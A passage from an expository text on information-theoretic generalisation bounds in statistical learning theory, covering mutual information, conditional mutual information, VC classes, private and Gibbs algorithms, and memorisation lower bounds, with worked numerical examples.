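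Each sample size in the table is sufficient under its own theorem's assumptions, and a particular algorithm may need far fewer examples. The table does not rank the theorems, because assuming at most 10 nats of max-information is much stronger than assuming at most 10 nats of mutual information, as the favourite-word filter illustrates.

Reducing $\delta$ fifty-fold adds less than 50% to the sample size under max-information, leakage or order-2 information. It multiplies the sample size by about 50 under mutual information or CMI, and by 2,500 when Markov's inequality is applied to the absolute gap. The bounds require fewer examples for algorithms that always fit their training data perfectly. For these algorithms, event transfer requires 2,139 examples at $\delta=0.05$ and CMI requires 2,886, but both numbers still grow like $1/\delta$.

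### How fast the information may grow

For large $n$, event transfer bounds the failure probability by about $I/(2\alpha^2n)$. Like the bound on the average gap, this depends on $I$ and $n$ only through $I/n$, the information per training example. With $\alpha=0.1$, bounding the failure probability by 5% requires about 1,000 examples per nat of information, and bounding it by 0.1% requires about 50,000.

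If an algorithm chooses among $k$ rules, the mutual information between the sample and the chosen rule is at most $\log k$ nats, however large the sample. For a million parameters stored at 64-bit precision, this limit is 44 million nats. At $\delta=0.05$, event transfer then requires 44 billion examples, whereas the union bound requires 2.2 billion. If we know only the number of rules, we should use the union bound. The mutual-information bound helps only when the mutual information is far below $\log k$, either because the algorithm nearly always returns the same rule or because its choice is mostly random.

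Xu and Raginsky handle real-valued parameters by rounding them. Suppose the parameter vector has $d$ coordinates and length at most $B$. A set of at most $(2B\sqrt{dn})^d$ points is enough to have one within $1/\sqrt n$ of every such vector, so the rounded output has at most

$$d\log\big(2B\sqrt{dn}\big)$$

nats of information. This grows like $\frac d2\log n$. With $d=10$, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, event transfer requires about 74,800 examples. The guarantee is for the rounded model, and it carries over to the original only if rounding barely changes the losses.

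Information also accumulates when several analyses reuse one data set. Xu and Raginsky point out that, by the chain rule, the total is the sum of the information each step reveals beyond the earlier outputs. Twenty steps that each add at most half a nat therefore stay within the table's 10 nats. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove a similar rule for the CMI of algorithms that run separately on the same data, but it fails if a later algorithm can use an earlier one's output.

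In some problems the information falls as the sample grows. Steinke and Zakynthinou's example is learning a parity rule, which looks at a fixed subset of $d$ input bits and reports whether an odd number of them are 1. If the inputs are uniformly random and one parity rule generates the labels, each wrong rule has an even chance of labelling any given example correctly. The probability that some wrong rule fits all $n$ examples is therefore at most $2^{d-n}$. Any learner that returns a parity rule with no training errors almost always returns the correct one, and its information is at most

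$$2^{d-n}(n\log2+1).$$

With 100 input bits and $\delta=0.05$, the union bound requires 3,651 examples, while the sharpest event-transfer formula requires 235, because $I/\delta$ is negligible by then. (Counting the wrong rules directly shows that 105 are enough.)

### Compression schemes

In a compression scheme of size $k$, one procedure selects $k$ training examples and another builds the final rule from them alone. Given the supersample, there are at most $(2n)^k$ possible selections, so Steinke and Zakynthinou conclude that the CMI is at most $k\log(2n)$. The learner that returns the lowest spam score has $k=1$, so with 100 emails this bound is 5.3 nats, whereas the direct calculation gave less than 1.39.

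Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization*, remove the logarithm for stable compression schemes, where deleting an example that the scheme did not select leaves the rule unchanged. To see why, take both members of pair $i$ together with the training examples from the other pairs, which makes $n+1$ examples in all. If the scheme, run on all of them, selects neither member of pair $i$, then by stability either member can be dropped without changing the rule. Coin $i$ then has no effect on the output. By symmetry, the scheme selects one or both members with probability at most $2k/(n+1)$. Each coin therefore contributes at most $2k\log2/(n+1)$ nats, and

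$$\mathrm{CMI}\le2k\log2.$$

A support vector machine, which separates two classes by the hyperplane with the widest margin, is a stable scheme of size $d+1$ in $d$ dimensions when the data are separable. In ten dimensions, its CMI is at most 15.2 nats at every sample size. The bound for algorithms with no training errors, combined with Markov's inequality, requires 4,400 examples for $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Without stability, the same calculation gives about 35,400. Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues note that compression schemes in general cannot avoid the factor of $\log n$, because some have an expected error of order $k\log n/n$.

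### Classes of finite VC dimension

A class with VC dimension $d$ can contain infinitely many rules, so $\log k$ may give no bound at all. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that every such class has an algorithm that minimises the training error and satisfies

$$\mathrm{CMI}\le d\log n+2.$$

The algorithm arranges the rules in a fixed order and returns the first one among those with the fewest training errors. (For an infinite class, the order must give every non-empty set of rules a first member. Such an order exists by the axiom of choice.) If two rules label all $2n$ examples in the supersample identically, they make the same number of training errors whatever the coins show, so the algorithm never returns the later one. The number of possible outputs is therefore at most the number of ways the class can label $2n$ points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, this number is at most $e^2n^d$, so its logarithm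 is at most $d\log n+2$.

Some algorithms that minimise training error lack this property, such as the threshold learner that encodes its data in the low-order digits. The fixed order prevents this encoding because it determines which of several equally good rules the algorithm outputs.

With this CMI in the tail bound, $n$ appears on both sides:

$$n\ge\frac{3(d\log n+2)+2}{\alpha^2\delta}.$$

For $d=10$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the condition is $n\ge60{,}000\log n+16{,}000$, which holds once $n$ reaches about 834,000. At that sample size, the bound on the CMI is 138 nats. With the optimal choice of the free parameter $v$ in the squared-gap bound, the requirement falls to about 550,000 examples. At $\delta=0.001$, the formula as printed requires 54 million.

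Classical VC theory needs a number of examples of order

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2},$$

which has no $\log n$ and depends only logarithmically on $1/\delta$. The constant depends on the proof, so a direct numerical comparison would be somewhat arbitrary. The count of possible outputs provides a fairer one, because it can be used in both kinds of bound. Since at most $e^2n^d$ outputs are possible once the supersample is known, we can use the conditional leakage bound, which here amounts to a union bound over those outputs. It requires about 26,200 examples at $\delta=0.05$ and 29,200 at $\delta=0.001$. Most of the 834,000 is therefore the cost of reducing the count to a bound on average information and then applying Markov's inequality.

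Xu and Raginsky reach VC classes with ordinary mutual information by splitting the data. Their algorithm uses the first part to choose a finite list of rules, one for each way in which the class can label those inputs, and then returns the rule on the list with the fewest errors on the second part. Given the first part, the list is fixed and has at most $(n_1+1)^d$ members. The expected gap between the true error and the error on the second part is therefore at most

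$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(n_1+1)}{2n_2}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two parts. With $d=10$ and 5,000 examples in each part, this is 0.092. If the learner already knows the distribution of the inputs, no splitting is necessary. Bassily, Moran and colleagues show that it can then learn any VC class with mutual information of order $d\log n$.

### Private algorithms

For an $\varepsilon$-differentially private algorithm, a standard bound on the mutual information is

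$$I(S;W)\le\frac{\varepsilon^2n}{2}.$$

The bound grows in proportion to $n$. Event transfer then gives a failure bound that approaches

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\alpha^2}$$

as $n$ grows, and never falls below it. With $\varepsilon=\alpha=0.1$, this limit is 25%. To certify a failure probability of 5% with $\alpha=0.1$, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.045, and for 0.1% it must be below 0.0063. Steinke and Zakynthinou's tail bound, with $\varepsilon^2n/2$ as the bound on CMI, has a limit six times as high.

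The problem comes from using only the mutual information. The spam filter that rarely returns the best of many useless words can have the same mutual information and fail about 25% of the time, so no bound based on mutual information alone can guarantee a lower failure rate. But a private algorithm cannot behave like this filter, because privacy restricts the information density itself.

To use this restriction, fix an output $w$. Replacing one training example changes $\imath(w,S)$ by at most $\varepsilon$. If $S$ is drawn independently of $w$, the average of $e^{\imath(w,S)}$ is 1, so by Jensen's inequality the average of $\imath(w,S)$ is at most zero. McDiarmid's method, which extends Hoeffding's estimate to functions that change little when one example changes, then gives

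$$\mathbb E_S\big[e^{r\,\imath(w,S)}\big]\le e^{r^2\varepsilon^2n/8}.$$

Inserting this into the definition of the order-$r$ information yields

$$I_r(S;W)\le\frac{r^2\varepsilon^2n}{8(r-1)}.$$

At $r=2$ the right-hand side is $\varepsilon^2n/2$, which also proves the bound on the mutual information, since $I_r$ never decreases with $r$. For $\varepsilon<2\alpha$ the best order in the tail bound is $r=4\alpha/\varepsilon$, and the result is

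$$\mathbb P(|G|>\alpha)\le2e^{-\alpha(2\alpha-\varepsilon)n}.$$

With $\varepsilon=\alpha=0.1$, 369 examples are now enough for $\delta=0.05$ and 761 for $\delta=0.001$. Both are about twice the number needed for an output chosen without using the data. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues had already used their monitor argument to derive exponentially small tail probabilities directly from privacy.

A weaker form of stability requires only that replacing one example changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most $\eta$. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that the CMI is then at most $\eta n$, whereas the mutual information can be infinite. For example, if an algorithm outputs one training example chosen at random, $\eta=1/n$ and the CMI is at most 1 nat.

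### The Gibbs algorithm

The Gibbs algorithm has an adjustable parameter that limits its information. It starts from a prior $Q$ over rules and draws its output with probability proportional to

$$Q(w)\,e^{-\gamma L_S(w)}.$$

At $\gamma=0$ the Gibbs algorithm ignores the data, and as $\gamma$ grows it concentrates on the rules with the lowest training error. Xu and Raginsky derive this algorithm from their bound. It minimises the expected training error plus $1/\gamma$ times the average divergence of its output distribution from $Q$. This average divergence is an upper bound on the mutual information.

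With a loss in $[0,1]$, the Gibbs algorithm is $(2\gamma/n)$-differentially private. Its mutual information is therefore at most $2\gamma^2/n$, which falls as the sample grows if $\gamma$ stays fixed. Zhu and Bu (2024), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of the Gibbs Algorithm*, use an exact formula for its expected gap:

$$\mathbb E[G]=\frac{I(S;W)+L(S;W)}{\gamma}.$$

Here $L(S;W)$ is the "lautum information" ("mutual" spelled backwards), which is the divergence with the joint distribution and the product of the marginals exchanged. They prove that for a bounded loss and fixed $\gamma$ the two kinds of information become equal as $n$ grows. The gap is then about $2I/\gamma$. Xu and Raginsky's general bound also limits the gap to $\sqrt{I/2n}$. Eliminating $I$ gives

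$$\mathbb E[G]\lesssim\frac{\gamma}{4n},$$

half of an earlier bound of $\gamma/(2n)$ that holds at every sample size. Zhu and Bu show that the constant is the best possible with an algorithm that guesses the outcome of a fair coin.

A small gap is not enough if the algorithm also has a high training error. For $k$ rules and a uniform prior, Xu and Raginsky bound the expected population risk by the risk of the best rule plus

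$$\frac{\log k}\gamma+\frac\gamma{2n}.$$

The first term is the error from using the data too little, and the second is the error from overfitting. Their sum is smallest at $\gamma=\sqrt{2n\log k}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\log k/n}$. (The paper prints $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, but the value of $\gamma$ it uses gives 1.5 times that.) At the best $\gamma$, the privacy bound on the information is $4\log k$, which is worse than the trivial bound of $\log k$. So when $\gamma$ is large enough to learn well, the privacy bound is no longer useful.

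A non-uniform prior can help, even when there are infinitely many rules. If we list the rules in order of preference and give the $i$-th a prior probability of $6/(\pi^2i^2)$, then setting $\gamma=\sqrt n$ makes the extra risk at most $(2\log i+1)/\sqrt n$, where $i$ is now the position of the best rule.

### Faster rates

Most of the bounds on the average gap shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ when the information is constant. For algorithms with a training error close to zero, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove

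$$\mathbb E[L_\mu(W)]\le2\,\mathbb E[L_S(W)]+\frac{3\,\mathrm{CMI}}n.$$

The proof subtracts a multiple of the training loss, rather than the training loss alone, from the ghosts' loss. For a loss in $[0,1]$, the mean square is at most the mean, so losses that are small on average also fluctuate little. The extra multiple of the training loss absorbs these fluctuations, which would otherwise produce the square root.

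For a VC class with $d=10$ and 10,000 examples, the CMI is at most 94 nats. If the average training error is 1%, this bound limits the expected true error to 4.8%, compared with 14.7% from the square-root bound. The square-root bound is better once the training error exceeds about 11%. With no training errors, the sharper bound $\mathrm{CMI}/(n\log2)$ and Markov's inequality reduce the number of examples required for $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ from 834,000 to about 30,400, but $\delta=0.001$ still requires 2.1 million.

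Wu and colleagues obtain fast rates without assuming a small training error. Let $w^*$ be the rule with the lowest population risk, and let $r(w,z)=\ell(w,z)-\ell(w^*,z)$ be the excess loss. Their "central condition" requires that, for some $\eta>0$ and $0<c\le1$,

$$\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-\eta r(W,Z)}\big]\le-c\,\eta\,\mathbb E[r(W,Z)],$$

where $W$ and $Z$ are independent. Roughly, a rule that is worse than $w^*$ on average must not beat it by much on many individual examples. Putting $-\eta r$ into the Donsker–Varadhan formula for each training example, and averaging, gives

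$$\mathbb E[L_\mu(W)-L_\mu(w^*)]\le\frac1c\,\mathbb E[L_S(W)-L_S(w^*)]+\frac1{c\eta n}\sum_{i=1}^nI(W;Z_i).$$

If an algorithm minimises training error, the first term on the right is zero or negative. The excess risk then shrinks as fast as the average information about a single example, rather than as fast as its square root.

When estimating the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian with unit variance, the condition holds with $\eta=1/4$ and $c$ just below 1/2. With 100 data points, the bound on the excess risk is 0.020, and the true value is 0.010. The bound on the generalisation gap is 0.030, while the original single-example bound is 0.143 and the true gap is 0.020.

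The original spam filter, whose 1,024 words all have a population risk of 0.5, violates the condition. The excess loss of any other word over $w^*$ averages zero but varies between emails, so by Jensen's inequality the left-hand side of the condition is positive while the right-hand side is zero. This filter could not achieve a fast rate anyway, because the gap of the best useless word shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

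Fast rates also require the information to stay bounded. Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds*, analyse a gradient method that fits a statistical model and adds Gaussian noise at every step. For a class of well-behaved models, a suitable noise level keeps the mutual information between data and output at or below $d/2$ nats, where $d$ is the number of parameters. After at least $n$ steps, the expected divergence between the fitted and true distributions is of order $d/n$. They also study an approximate Bayesian method for logistic regression, for which an earlier analysis gave $d\log(nd)/n$. They again obtain $d/n$, plus an optimisation error that shrinks with the number of steps. The improvement comes from a "localised" prior, which is used only in the proof and concentrates near the good parameters. A prior fixed in advance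 has to spread its probability more widely, which adds a factor of $\log n$ to the bound.

### The $\log n$ conjecture

The bound $\mathrm{CMI}\le d\log n+2$ gives average guarantees worse than the best classical ones by a power of $\log n$. Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that a better algorithm could achieve a CMI of order $d$. They stated the conjecture for "realizable" data, which some rule in the class labels perfectly, and for arbitrary data. In both versions the algorithm must be "proper", meaning it returns a rule from the class, but it may make slightly more training errors than the best rule.

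*On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes* (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) disproved the conjecture for realizable data. Suppose a proper learner had a training error of order $d/n$ and a CMI bounded by some function $f(d)$. By the bound for small training errors, its expected true error would be at most a constant times $(d+f(d))/n$. By Markov's inequality, a number of examples proportional to $1/\alpha$ would then be enough for an error below $\alpha$ in, say, 99.5% of runs. But for some VC classes every proper learner needs at least on the order of $\frac d\alpha\log\frac1\alpha$ examples, which exceeds any fixed multiple of $1/\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small enough. So for these classes, no function of $d$ alone can bound the CMI of a proper learner with such a low training error.

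The obstacle is properness, and it affects only some classes. Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues prove a CMI bound of order $d\log(\mathfrak s/d)$ for classes with a finite star number $\mathfrak s$. The star number is the largest number of points for which the class allows some labelling and also every labelling that differs from it at exactly one point. Thresholds have a star number of 2. The class containing the rule that flags nothing and all the rules that flag a single email has a star number equal to the number of possible emails.

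Improper learners, which may return rules outside the class, can avoid the lower bound. One of them is the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which has an expected error of at most $d/n$ on realizable data. Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues bound its evaluated CMI by $d\log((n+1)/d)+2d\log2$, which still contains the logarithm. *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information* (2022) recovers the optimal rate for this algorithm by changing the supersample to $n+1$ examples with one left out. When a learner with no training errors mislabels the omitted example, its losses identify that example and so reveal $\log(n+1)$ nats. Dividing the information by $\log(n+1)$ therefore bounds the error. For the one-inclusion graph algorithm the information is at most

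$$\frac d{n+1}\big(2\log(n+1)+1\big),$$

so the logarithms cancel and the expected error is at most about $2d/n$.

Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, removed the logarithm from the original paired construction. Their learner takes a majority vote of five base learners, with some randomisation, and its evaluated CMI is of order $d$ on realizable data. This is consistent with the negative result because a majority vote of rules need not belong to the class. (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues had shown that proper learners cannot achieve this even for evaluated CMI.)

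For realizable data, the conjecture is false as stated, but it is true for evaluated CMI if the learner may be improper. These results do not settle the version for arbitrary data, which allows an excess training error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The resulting guarantee is too weak to contradict the lower bound for proper learners.

Removing $\log n$ does not change how the sample size depends on $\delta$. If the expected error is of order $d/n$, Markov's inequality gives a sample size of order $d/(\alpha\delta)$. The best learners for realizable data need only $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\alpha$ examples, up to a constant. Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that CMI seems unable to give optimal sample sizes for high-probability guarantees.

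## Algorithms whose information is large or infinite

Some algorithms learn well even though their output carries too much information for the bounds to be useful. A deterministic algorithm, which computes $W=\mathcal A(S)$ for some map $\mathcal A$, has infinite mutual information whenever no single value of $W$ has positive probability, as in the Gaussian mean example. This is because the equation $W=\mathcal A(S)$ always holds for the true pair of data and output, but would hold with probability zero if the two were independent.

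Storing parameters with finite precision makes the information finite, but often still too large for a useful bound. If each of $d$ parameters carries 64 bits about the data, the bound on the average gap for a loss in $[0,1]$ exceeds 1, and is therefore vacuous, when $d$ is above about $n/22$. CMI is at most $n\log2$ nats, but at that maximum the corresponding bound is 1.18, which is also vacuous.

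### Thresholds

A threshold has only one parameter, yet Bassily, Moran and colleagues proved that learning one can require an unbounded amount of information. Suppose that every email has a whole-number score from 1 to $N$, and that spam consists of the emails at or above an unknown cut-off. A learner receives $n$ labelled emails and returns a threshold that makes no training errors. For every such learner there is a distribution on which

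$$I(S;W)=\Omega\left(\frac{\log\log N}{n^2}\right)\text{ bits},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ means at least a constant multiple of $x$.

For deterministic learners, the proof uses a table. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$, where $j > i$, is the threshold the learner chooses after training on $n-2$ non-spam emails with score 1, then a non-spam email with score $i$, then a spam email with score $j$. To avoid training errors, this threshold must be above $i$ and at most $j$. The table is symmetric, and its $i$-th diagonal entry is $i$.

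If $N$ is a power of two, some row must contain at least $\log_2N+1$ different values. The proof is by induction. Suppose the claim holds for size $N$, and take a table of size $2N$. The upper-left quarter contains only values up to $N$ and has a row $r$ with $\log_2N+1$ different ones. The lower-right quarter contains only values above $N$ and has a column $c$ with equally many. If the entry where row $r$ meets column $c$ is above $N$, it adds a new value to the row; otherwise it adds one to the column. By symmetry every column is also a row, so some row has at least $\log_2(2N)+1$ different values.

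A learner can try to reveal little information by always choosing the available number whose binary form ends in the most zeros. With $N=8$ and $i=1$, it returns 1 for $j=1$, 2 for $j=2$ and $j=3$, 4 for $j=4$ to $j=7$, and 8 for $j=8$. That makes four different values, which is the minimum.

The distribution on which the learner's output reveals the most information depends on this row. At least $\frac12\log_2N$ of the row's distinct values lie on one side of the diagonal, say the right. The distribution gives score $r$ a probability of about $1/2n$, spreads another $1/2n$ over the columns that hold those values, and gives the rest to score 1. With a probability of order $1/n^2$, the training set then has the form used in the table, and the threshold identifies the column, which gives $\log_2(\frac12\log_2N)$ bits of information.

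The factor $1/n^2$ appears because the two informative emails have to come last. If the learner ignores the order of its examples, those emails can be anywhere, and the probability rises to about 9%. With 64-bit scores, such a learner reveals at least about half a bit on its worst distribution. For an upper bound, Bassily, Moran and colleagues analyse a learner that picks at random among all thresholds with no training errors. It reveals at most $\log_2\log_2N+1$ bits, or 7 bits for 64-bit scores. Event transfer then requires 1,109 examples for $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Only 36 are necessary, but the bound is far from vacuous. The lower bound matters mainly for real-valued scores, where $N$ is infinite.

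Bassily, Moran and colleagues left open whether a learner could keep its information small by making some training errors or by returning a rule that is not a threshold. Livni and Moran, in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, showed that it cannot. They fixed the sample size and considered any learner whose error is below 1/4 with probability 99%. For every number $K$, there is a distribution on which the divergence of the learner's output distribution from any prior exceeds $K$ in at least about 5% of runs. Mutual information is the average of such a divergence, so it is unbounded too.

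The proof uses a large set of scores on which the learner's behaviour depends almost entirely on the order of the training scores, not on their values. An accurate learner's predictions must change somewhere between low and high scores. On this set they change at a training score, and so reveal that score. The set exists only if $N$ is enormous, and the resulting lower bound on the sample size grows like $\log^*N$, the number of times one must take the logarithm of $N$ to reach 1 or less. For 64-bit scores, $\log^*N$ is 5.

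If the distribution of the scores is known, a learner can avoid the problem by choosing only among thresholds at every fifth percentile. This leaves about 20 possible outputs and at most 3 nats of information, whatever $N$ is. A low-information learner therefore exists for every distribution, but no single learner works for all of them. Conditioning on a supersample also avoids the problem, since the learner that returns the lowest spam score has a CMI below 2 bits.

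### Gradient descent on convex problems

The difficulty in stochastic convex optimisation comes from the number of dimensions, not numerical precision. The output $w$ is a vector in the $d$-dimensional unit ball. The loss on each example is convex in $w$ and $L$-Lipschitz, which means that moving $w$ by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Lr$. Gradient descent repeatedly moves $w$ a small step in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest, and moves $w$ back to the ball whenever it leaves. With $L=1$, $n^2$ steps and a step size of $n^{-3/2}$, a stability argument bounds the expected gap of gradient descent by $8/\sqrt n$ for every $d$.

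*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple problem in which the information-theoretic bounds do not shrink. Each example is a vector with a single 1 in a random position and zeros elsewhere, and the loss of $w$ on an example $z$ is $-\langle w,z\rangle$. With $n$ examples the dimension is $2n^2$, so 100 examples give a dimension of 20,000. If those 100 examples are all different, gradient descent returns a vector with the value 0.1 in the 100 positions where a training example has its 1, and 0 everywhere else. The training loss is $-0.1$ and the population loss is almost zero, so the gap is about 0.1.

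The output shows which example of a pair was in the training set, unless the ghost's position also occurred in training. That happens with probability at most $1/2n$, so the CMI is at least $n-\frac12$ bits, or 99.5 of a possible 100. The losses alone give just as much information, because they are non-zero only at the training positions. With this much evaluated CMI, the bound for Lipschitz losses by Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues is 2.35, but the generalisation gap in this problem cannot exceed 2.

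Much of the looseness comes from the scale of the loss. The bound allows for losses between $-1$ and 1, but the output's losses are either 0 or $-0.1$. If all the examples in the supersample are different, using this smaller range in the CMI proof gives a bound of 0.118. This is no improvement, because losses between $-0.1$ and 0 already limit the gap to 0.1.

A common remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the final output, bound the generalisation gap of the noisy model, and add the difference in loss between the two models. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues construct a second problem in which no amount of noise works. The examples are random strings of zeros and ones in a dimension of order $n^22^n$. For 100 examples, about 15,000 of the coordinates are zero in every training example. Gradient descent moves each of these coordinates about 0.0004 away from zero. A ghost example is almost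 certain to have a 1 in at least one of them, so the moved coordinates identify the training set.

Hiding the marks would require noise of comparable size in every coordinate. But the population loss includes half the squared length of $w$, which has about $10^{34}$ coordinates, so any noise above roughly $10^{-17}$ per coordinate makes the loss too large. With less noise, the CMI is of order $n$ and the mutual information of order $n^3$. The combined bound stays above a constant even if we choose the noise with full knowledge of the distribution, while the true gap is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The same construction also makes two PAC-Bayes bounds vacuous with constant probability.

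### What every accurate learner reveals

These examples concern one algorithm, and a different algorithm could perhaps learn equally well while revealing less. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proved a lower bound for all accurate learners. The examples are vectors of $d$ random signs scaled to length 1, with an unknown bias in each coordinate. The loss is the squared distance $\|w-z\|^2$, so the task is to estimate a mean. Let $\varepsilon$ be the expected excess risk, the amount by which the population risk exceeds the lowest possible. If a learner reaches some $\varepsilon<1/54$ on every distribution with $n$ examples, then on at least one distribution

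$$I(S;W)\ge\sum_{i=1}^nI(W;Z_i)=\tilde\Omega\left(\frac d{\varepsilon^5n^6}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

The proof adapts a "fingerprinting" argument from privacy research. If the bias of a coordinate is random, an accurate estimate of it must be correlated with the sample's random deviations from that bias, because the sample is the learner's only evidence about it. Livni shows that, because of this correlation, the learner's output must contain a small amount of information about the sample in many of the coordinates, and these amounts add up.

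At the usual accuracy of $\varepsilon\approx1/\sqrt n$, the information is at least of order $d/n^{7/2}$, so the bound on the gap is at least of order $\sqrt d/n^{9/4}$. This exceeds $1/\sqrt n$ once $d>n^{7/2}$, which is ten million dimensions for 100 examples. The constant in the proof is below $10^{-28}$, however, so the theorem describes growth rates, not practical sample sizes. Direct calculation gives much more information for the most natural learner, which returns the mean of the training examples. With 100 examples whose coordinates are fair random signs, its output carries 3.03 nats per coordinate.

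Livni left open whether CMI could give better results. A learner can limit its CMI to $k$ bits by using only $k$ of its $n$ examples. Ignoring constants, its excess risk is $1/\sqrt k$ and the CMI bound on its generalisation gap is $\sqrt{k/n}$. The best compromise, $k=\sqrt n$, makes both quantities 0.1 with 10,000 examples, whereas a learner that uses all the data can reach an excess risk of 0.01.

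Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, answered the question by characterising the trade-off between accuracy and CMI. In a dimension of at least order $n^2\log n$, every learner that reaches excess risk $\varepsilon$ with high probability has, on some distribution, a CMI of at least order $1/\varepsilon^2$. At excess risk $1/\sqrt n$, the learner must therefore reveal a constant fraction of the coins. The bound also implies that using only part of the data is essentially the best way to keep CMI low in the general convex case. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at some minimum rate, the lower bound is of order $1/\varepsilon$.

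The table compares the four constructions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last two rows assume an excess risk of $1/\sqrt n$.

| Source | Learner | Dimension | Information forced | Resulting bound | True gap or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | Gradient descent | $2n^2$ | Evaluated CMI of $n$ | Constant | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | Gradient descent with added noise | $n^22^n$ | CMI of $n$, mutual information of $n^3$ | Constant | $1/\sqrt n$ |
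| Livni | Every accurate learner | Any $d$ | Mutual information of $d/n^{7/2}$ | $\sqrt d/n^{9/4}$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Attias and colleagues | Every accurate learner | At least $n^2$ | CMI of $n$ | Constant | $1/\sqrt n$ |

Attias and colleagues define memorisation as the information that a learner reveals about its training examples. The proof in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* counts the training examples that have an unusually large inner product with the output. For example, if the output is the mean of 100 training examples of 10,000 fair signs each, a training example has an inner product of about 0.01 with the mean, because it contributed one hundredth of the mean. A new example has an inner product of about 0. The standard deviation is about 0.001 in both cases, so the inner products are ten standard deviations apart and anyone can check whether a given example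 was in the training set. Yet the generalisation gap is only 0.02, because each example has very little influence on the output.

An information bound may fail only because of the way we measure information, as with the learner that returns the lowest spam score. Attias and colleagues' result is stronger, because it shows that every accurate learner must memorise on at least one distribution. This result depends on the family of distributions, the high dimension and the sample size. A learner that already knew the mean could return it without using the data, and a learner with far more than $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples can ignore most of them.

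An information bound can be non-vacuous even where memorisation is unavoidable. Livni uses the version for bounded losses, which gives $\sigma=2$ because the squared distance on the unit ball ranges from 0 to 4. With 100 examples whose coordinates have fair random signs, the bound for the training mean is then $0.49\sqrt d$. But for any fixed $w$, the random signs largely cancel, so the loss is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=2/\sqrt d$. With this value, the bound is 0.49 and the single-example version is 0.20, in every dimension. Both are loose, since the true gap is 0.02. This improvement requires knowing that the coordinates are independent.

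### Noise, rounding and chaining

A lower bound that covers every accurate learner still applies after adding noise to the output or rounding it, as long as the altered output is accurate. Livni makes this point about rounding. Because the loss is Lipschitz, moving the output to the nearest point of a sufficiently fine grid barely changes its risk, so the rounded algorithm is still an accurate learner. Xu and Raginsky's calculation showed that rounding limits the information to about $d\log n$ nats, but this only gives a generalisation bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ up to logarithms.

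Noise added to the training mean must have a standard deviation of about 0.01 in each coordinate to blur the difference of 0.01 between the inner products. In 10,000 dimensions, this noise raises the excess risk from 0.01 to about 1.

Chu and Raginsky's series of increasingly fine approximations is a form of chaining, which Lu and colleagues list among the remedies for infinite mutual information. Let $W_k$ be the output rounded to within $2^{-k}$, with $W_0=0$ and each rounding a coarser version of the next. The gap of $W$ is the sum of the changes in the gap from one rounding to the next. Two successive roundings are at most $3\cdot2^{-k}$ apart, so for an $L$-Lipschitz loss the decoupling argument gives

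$$\mathbb E[L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)]\le3L\sum_{k\ge1}2^{-k}\sqrt{\frac{2I(S;W_k)}n}.$$

In one dimension, each extra binary digit adds at most about one bit of information, while its weight in the sum halves, so the total is finite even if $I(S;W)$ is infinite. Chaining helps much less in high dimensions. For fair signs, the training mean has length about $1/\sqrt n$, and any rounding fine enough to distinguish it from zero carries information of order $d$. The corresponding term in the sum is of order $\sqrt d/n$, so the bound again grows with the dimension, whereas the true gap is $2/n$.

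### Random projection

In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) project the algorithm's output onto random directions before rounding it. They recover bounds of order $1/\sqrt n$ for some of the problems on which the earlier bounds fail.

A version with a single bit shows how this can work for mean estimation. A vector $\theta$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian entries is drawn without using the data. The bit $B=\pm1$ equals the sign of $\langle\theta,W\rangle$ with probability $(1+\|W\|)/2$, and the opposite sign otherwise. For a given $W$, the random vector $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,B\,\theta$ has mean $W$. The expected gap depends only on the part of the squared distance that involves both the output and the data, which is $-2\langle w,z\rangle$. This part is linear in $w$, so if we keep only this part as the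 loss, the random vector has the same expected gap as $W$.

Once $\theta$ is known, the vector depends on the data only through $B$, which carries at most $\log2$ nats. For independent random signs, the mutual-information bound, averaged over $\theta$, becomes

$$\mathbb E[L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)]\le\sqrt{\frac{4\pi\log2}n}\approx\frac{2.95}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 100 examples this is 0.295, whatever the dimension and whatever learner produced $W$.

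The result does not contradict the lower bounds, because the random vector is a useless estimate of the mean: in 10,000 dimensions its length is about 125, while the true mean lies in the unit ball. The projection preserves the gap but not the accuracy, so it can provide a generalisation bound for a model that memorises its data. The one-bit bound uses no special property of the learner, and here a classical bound for all vectors in the unit ball is slightly better, at $2/\sqrt n$. For losses that are not linear in this way, projection may change the gap, and the bound must then include that change.

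### Losses and loss differences

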